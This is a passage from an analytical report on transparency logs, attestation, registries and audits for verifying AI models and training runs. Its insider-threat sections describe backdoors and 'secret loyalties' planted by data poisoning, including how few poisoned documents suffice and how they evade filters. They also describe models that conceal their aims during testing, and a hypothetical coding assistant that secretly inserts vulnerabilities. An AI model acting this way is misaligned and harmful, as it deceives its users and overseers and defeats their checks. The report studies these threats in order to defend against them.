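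The platform must ban users' own code because anyone who could run programs on the training machine could falsify the record. The ban also makes the platform unsuitable for advanced research. The prototype handles only a few standard tasks, such as sorting images into categories, whereas companies that train large models constantly rewrite their training code. Atlas allows much more freedom because the hardware records whatever code runs.

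The operator of AIBoMGen is in much the same position as a CA. A dishonest operator, or an intruder like the one at DigiNotar, could sign a false record that passed every check. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. Adding protected hardware later could also reduce the trust placed in the operator.

Neither system requires anyone to reject a model without a record. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that organisations set such a rule for themselves. Before a model enters a company's systems, a program would check the signed claims about its data, code and training, then admit the model, block it or hold it for a person to review. The proposal has no test results yet. Its effect on developers would depend on how many customers adopted it, since one company's refusal would put much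 less pressure on them than Chrome's puts on certificate authorities.

### Proving what was in a dataset

A newspaper may want to know whether an AI company trained on its articles, and the company may be willing to answer but not to publish the rest of its data. Meiklejohn's team propose that the company build a Merkle tree over the training items and publish the top hash with the model. The company can later prove that a particular item is or is not in that set.

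The sorted tree that Dahlberg and Pulls designed for certificate logs would reveal too much, because it proves that an entry is absent by showing its neighbours. In a training set, those would be other people's documents. The new design hides them with two changes:

```
position = H( F(secret key, item) )
leaf     = H( item, random number )
```

H is a hash function and F is a verifiable random function. Only the holder of the secret key can compute F, but anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The positions look random, so an item's neighbours reveal nothing about their contents. The random number in each leaf prevents outsiders from testing guesses against the hash.

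Suppose an article belongs at position 5127. The company proves that this is the correct position and then uses hashes from the tree to prove that nothing is there. The newspaper learns that the article is not in the set but learns nothing about the other items. If the article is there, the company gives an inclusion proof instead.

In the team's tests, building a tree of 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. Larger sets would not fit in the test machine's memory, so OPEN-1B's dataset of 332 million documents would need a version that uses disk storage, which the team considers feasible.

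The proofs apply only to exact copies. If the company's copy of the article has one extra comma or includes the page's menu, it has a different position in the tree. The company could then prove that the newspaper's version is absent, even though it trained on nearly the same text. To be useful in a copyright dispute, the scheme would need an agreed way to clean and divide documents before hashing them.

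### Linking the dataset to the training run

A company could also train on a pirated book, leave it out of the committed set and give a valid proof that the set does not contain the book. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are meaningful only if the commitment covers the data the company actually used, and they suggest three ways to establish that it does.

A regulator who is allowed to see the data could check a proof-of-training-data transcript. The company could publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed data produced the weights, but nobody has made such proofs practical for large models. Training could also run in a protected environment that builds the commitment itself and signs it, much as Atlas signs its hashes.

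The hash of each OPEN-1B step covers the batch of data as well as the weights. If a secret run were reproducible and hashed in the same way, a regulator could also repeat some of its steps exactly, confirm the hashes and check that every document in those batches belongs to the committed set. The odds of detection would be the same as for OPEN-1B's volunteers. Checking 1% of the steps would probably expose a large collection of hidden books, but could easily miss a single one.

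### Training runs that nobody declared

A Merkle tree can prove that nobody has changed a record since it entered the log. A replay or an attestation can provide evidence that the record was true when the developer wrote it. None of these methods can show that the developer recorded every run. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, but unrecorded training runs face no such check, and the developer can use the resulting model privately.

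The chips, however, are hard to hide in large numbers, so proposals for finding secret runs concentrate on them. The fullest survey is by Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They imagine governments, such as those of the United States and China, checking each other's compliance with a limit on large training runs. They give rough estimates of how feasible each method is and how long it would take to prepare:

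| Method | Feasibility | Time needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year | The contents are highly secret |
| Repeating parts of declared runs | Medium | 1–5 years | Both sides must trust the data centre that repeats them |
| Secure processors that monitor the chips | Medium | 2–5 years | Requires new hardware |
| Slow connections between small groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | New training methods may need less communication |
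| Accounting for all chip time | Medium | Under 1 year | Declared work may not match what the chips did |

The survey's high rating for the registry means only that developers could start keeping one soon. The entries could still be false, so the survey pairs the registry with partial repeats of training runs. OPEN-1B has since shown that a repeat can match the original run exactly, at least for a small model, though it is expensive. Two rival governments would still need a data centre that both trust with their most secret code.

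The secure processors would build on Shavit's idea of logging on the chip. One version puts a second processor next to the AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The second processor could copy the chip's memory and compare it with the registry. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

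Slow connections between groups of chips avoid the need to inspect code. Chips in a group of, say, 128 would have fast links to each other but only slow links outside the group. The slow links could carry users' questions and a model's text answers, but not the huge volumes of data that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras. The limits might interfere with permitted uses, such as generating video.

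Accounting for all chip time comes closest to a test of completeness. A developer adds up the work that inspectors have verified and shows that too little chip time remains for a forbidden run. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In the survey's example, a run declared as 10^25 operations actually takes 1.5 × 10^25. A developer who falsely claimed that extra work could hide more than a thousand runs the size of OPEN-1B in the difference.

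This kind of accounting can therefore rule out only large secret runs. Fine-tuning a finished model takes far less computing, and Shavit acknowledged that it can cause serious harm and that chip inspections would not catch it. Many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already in use in 2023 also lacked the security features his plan required.

Scher and Thiergart stress that governments can often make up for missing technology with more access. Inspectors could read the code running on the chips, though this would expose secrets. They also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which have worked in other fields and could help check almost any claim about training. An employee who took part in an undeclared run can report it even if it used too few chips to show up in the accounts.

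## What a log would show of misuse inside an AI company

Certificate Transparency guards against misuse by a CA's own staff as well as by intruders, and AI companies also face threats from insiders. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider staff recruited by a foreign intelligence service, staff with a personal grievance, and executives tempted to use a very powerful model for their own ends. They think insider attacks are moderately likely. Criminal penalties deter people, but those who work on a model already have access to it.

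Suppose an AI company enters the hash of every model it releases in a public log and keeps a hashed record of every training run it declares. Whether these records would expose misuse by an insider depends heavily on what the insider does.

### Replacing the approved weights

Suppose an AI company tests a model, approves it and logs its hash. If an employee then replaces the file on the servers with a version containing a backdoor, anyone who hashes the running model and looks up the result in the log will discover the swap.

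Customers can make this comparison only if the service offers attestation, as WhatsApp's does. Otherwise the company's own security staff have to make it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodic checks that the models in service match their reference hashes, but these can miss a swap that is reversed before the next check. If staff check once a day at a random time, they have a 2 in 24 chance, or about 8%, of catching a swap that lasts two hours. A server that loads only weights with a valid signature does not leave this gap.

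The employee could instead get the bad version approved. To make this harder, Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each deployment. They also want a log of who approved it, what tests they ran and how the model should behave. DigiNotar also required two people to approve a certificate request, but the intruder who controlled its servers bypassed the rule and deleted records. The machine that loads the weights therefore has to verify the approvals itself, and the people whose actions the log records must not be able to change it. A company could keep the entries private and publish only the internal log's signed tree head each day. An auditor who later saw the entries could confirm that nobody had removed any.

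Executives are harder to control. They can often override security measures, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. If one executive appoints all the approvers, requiring three signatures may add little protection.

A hash of the weights also does not cover the system prompt. An insider could activate an existing backdoor by adding a phrase to the prompt, without changing the weights, so the company has to log its system prompts as well.

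### Serving a different model to chosen customers

An insider who wants to deceive only a few customers can leave the approved model running for everyone else, much as a dishonest log operator can show a second tree to one victim. Companies may also have a commercial motive to swap models. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe a provider that advertises one model and runs a cheaper one.

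The public log looks normal throughout, because the approved model's hash is still there. To expose the substitution, customers need evidence of which weights produced their answers. Attestation can supply it. Allen and colleagues also describe a newer, statistical method:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. For each answer, it commits to the intermediate values that the model computed in every layer.
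3. The customer's software picks one output value at random and traces it back to the input. At each layer, the provider has to reveal the weights and values needed to verify that step.

A substitute model would produce values that do not fit the published weights. The method adds only milliseconds to each answer, far less than a zero-knowledge proof would. But its strong guarantees so far cover only a provider that runs the wrong model and commits to the values it computed. A determined insider might instead invent values that fit the weights, which is harder to catch.

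Customers would also have to compare hashes with one another, because if the insider logs the second model too, everyone gets a valid proof for a logged hash. An unfamiliar hash would not prove misuse, since a company may run several versions at once while it tries out an update. Comparing hashes would not detect a single model trained to recognise certain people and treat them differently, because all customers would see the same hash.

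### Training a hidden loyalty into a logged model

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish a backdoor from a secret loyalty, which needs no trigger. A model with a secret loyalty would scheme on an attacker's behalf in many situations. They consider secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat and expect that models may soon become capable of them.

Suppose an employee adds training examples meant to create such a loyalty, under a harmless-sounding name, to a run that the company records in full. The record would contain nothing false, and an auditor could replay every step, get the same weights and confirm that every customer receives them.

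Nobody is likely to find the examples by reading the data. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Banerjee and Aarne work out what this means for a developer whose filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text from a training set of 100 trillion tokens:

```
needed after filtering:    250 × 1,150 tokens          =  287,500 tokens
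needed before filtering:   287,500 / 0.001             =  287.5 million tokens
share of the data:         287.5 million / 100 trillion  ≈  0.0003%
```

Some poisoned examples also look harmless. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, an AI reviewer failed to filter them out even when given a full description of the attack. These results mostly concern backdoors, and it is unclear whether poisoning public data could create a sophisticated loyalty in a model. An insider with access to the later stages of training has more control over what the model learns.

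Testing the finished model may not reveal misuse, because tests cover only some of the situations the model will meet, and a model that conceals its aims may behave well in every test. Examining the weights can reveal some backdoors that behavioural tests miss, but according to Allen and colleagues, no method is effective in general.

Their survey lists "transparent AI is trustworthy AI" as a common misconception. A record of the training data may be false, and even someone who knows the data exactly cannot tell from it how the model will behave. The survey also called it infeasible to check weights against a recorded training process. OPEN-1B made this possible for a small model the following month, but a perfect replay only establishes how the weights were produced, not whether the model can be trusted.

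The log becomes useful once someone suspects that a model has a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every change to the training data so that investigators can find where poisoned data was added. Data for the later stages of training is mostly private, so few people should have been able to tamper with it.

### Why a certificate is easier to judge

Google needed only its own records to recognise that it had not ordered Symantec's certificate for google.com, and it had every reason to look.

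A model's log entry is a hash, which doesn't reveal the model's aims. Even with access to the weights, nobody can translate billions of numbers into a list of aims to compare with the intended ones. The company that trained the model knows best what it was supposed to do, but the insider works there. With certificates, the CA that might misbehave and the domain owner who checks are usually separate organisations, whereas an AI company has both roles.

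### Using a model that nobody logged

An insider may misuse a model without ever releasing it. An executive could have a small team secretly train a model, or remove the safety training from a copy of a released one, and use it inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a chief executive who automates influence operations to shape policy and public debate.

The public log would contain no entry for such a model. Unlike the empty logs in the eMudhra case, this absence would prove nothing, because a company's own computers will run any weights its staff load, logged or not.

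Evidence would have to come from inside the company, for example from records of chip use or file access. Retraining a copy of an existing model takes too little chip time to stand out, so the most likely source is an employee who knows about the project.

The company could regularly sign a statement that its log lists every model it runs above a certain size. An employee who knew of an unlisted model above that size could then show that the statement was false. Without such a statement, the company could leave a model out of the log without lying.

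### What logs still contribute

A log may deter insiders even if it can't reveal their motives. Someone who sends a bad model through the normal approval process leaves a permanent record, with a date and signatures, that investigators may examine years later. The deterrent is weaker if the insider expects that nobody will ever recognise the entry as suspicious.

The better argument for a log is that it preserves evidence for a later inquiry. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an AI coding tool in 2028 that secretly adds security holes to the programs it writes. Its developer finds out after nine months, and everyone has to treat all the code from that period as suspect. If the developer had logged each version's hash and its customers had recorded which version they used, they could have cleared the code written by unaffected versions. Investigators could also examine the exact model involved, if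 somebody had kept the weights.

A whistleblower could report a dangerous model by giving its hash and the date of its log entry, without taking the weights out of the company. The company could not delete the entry unnoticed. Auditors could use the entry to demand test results and approval records, much as the root programs used the 127 certificates to question Symantec.

### Who could refuse an unlogged model

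Browsers made CT effective by rejecting unlogged certificates. A single customer has little such influence over an AI company, but the law could make many customers act together. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government register of the most advanced models and fines for businesses that use unregistered ones. It compares this with the rule that American pharmacies must verify that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. A phone maker or search company facing such fines would demand proof of registration from its supplier.

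This proposal is the closest to what browsers do, because it removes the market for unlisted models. McKernon and colleagues also suggest a visible stamp for registered models, like the padlock in a browser. But visitors to the attackers' copy of google.com.gh would have seen a normal padlock. A stamp would likewise confirm only that a developer had registered a model, but users might take it as a promise that the model was safe.

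Cloud providers could refuse to load unlogged weights on the machines they rent out. Unlike a rule for the developer's customers, this would cover models that the developer uses only internally. But Google and Meta have their own data centres, so they would be enforcing the rule on themselves, and other providers would risk losing very large clients.

Governments could require logging by law or make it a condition of their own purchases. Banerjee and Aarne favour the purchasing condition and cite a survey in which 64% of American federal employees used AI at least several times a week. So far, US policy has relied on voluntary arrangements. The June 2026 executive order on early government access to the models most capable in cybersecurity gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier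 Models* (2026).

### A government registry compared with a public log

Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, developers would tell the government about a model's size, computing power, training data, security and test results. Officials would learn far more from this than from a hash, but the public could check only whether a particular model was registered.

The registry would be poor at catching the insiders described here. The proposal's summary of what developers must submit does not mention a hash of the weights, and developers would review their entries only twice a year. An employee could replace the weights, or serve a different version to a few customers, without making the entry visibly wrong. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public, so a model used only inside the company would never appear in the registry.

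A confidential registry would also exclude people like Ayer, who found many of the failures in CT without holding any official position. One improvement would be to require a hash in each entry and publish it in a public log. Officials would have the details, and outsiders with the weights or an attestation could verify that nobody had substituted another model for the registered one.

### The auditors due by the end of December 2026

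On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on controls for their most advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

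The White House announced dates on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for technical controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim for the board committee to have held a first compliance review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

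An auditor with enough access could investigate things that neither a log nor a registry would show:

| Insider's act | Public log of hashes | Registry as proposed | External auditor with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces approved weights | Exposes it if someone hashes the running model | Unlikely to help | Can hash the running model and inspect approvals |
| Serves chosen customers a different model | Exposes it if customers can link answers to hashes | Unlikely to help | Can inspect the serving systems |
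| Trains in a hidden loyalty | Preserves evidence for later | Gives officials some background | Can examine data and weights, with no certainty of finding it |
| Uses an unlogged model internally | No entry | No entry | Can examine chip use and interview staff |

The accord does not guarantee such access. It covers training as well as deployment, so an auditor would have grounds to ask about internal models, but it creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

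The companies also hire their own auditors. McKernon and colleagues, writing two years earlier, warned that governments risk conflicts of interest when they leave oversight to private firms, and cited the credit ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Symantec's partner CrossCert left some of its CAs out of an audit to save money. Auditors who report to an independent board committee can bypass a chief executive who is the suspect, which is an advantage over purely internal controls. But outsiders cannot repeat an audit the way they can repeat a search of a public log.

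Auditors and logs would work better together. If the company published the tree head of its internal records before the auditor arrived, it could not rewrite those records for the audit, although it could still have kept false records from the start.

### Secrecy and security

McKernon and colleagues want most of their registry kept confidential because its contents could help rivals and attackers. The locations of data centres and the names of people with access to a model would be useful to thieves and saboteurs. Details of a model's design could intensify competition between developers, and test results could show criminals what they could use a model for.

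These are strong objections to publishing registry entries or full training records, but they hardly apply to hashes. The only revealing part of an entry is its date, because competitors could see how often a company finishes a new model. The company could conceal this in an internal log by adding blank entries at a steady rate.

Inspecting the training itself is more sensitive. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters secret, since an attacker who knows how a filter works can write poisoned text that gets past it. They suggest dividing the work so that no team understands the whole system, but acknowledge that this slows development and concentrates power in the few people who understand it. If one of those few misuses the system, hardly anyone else will be able to notice.
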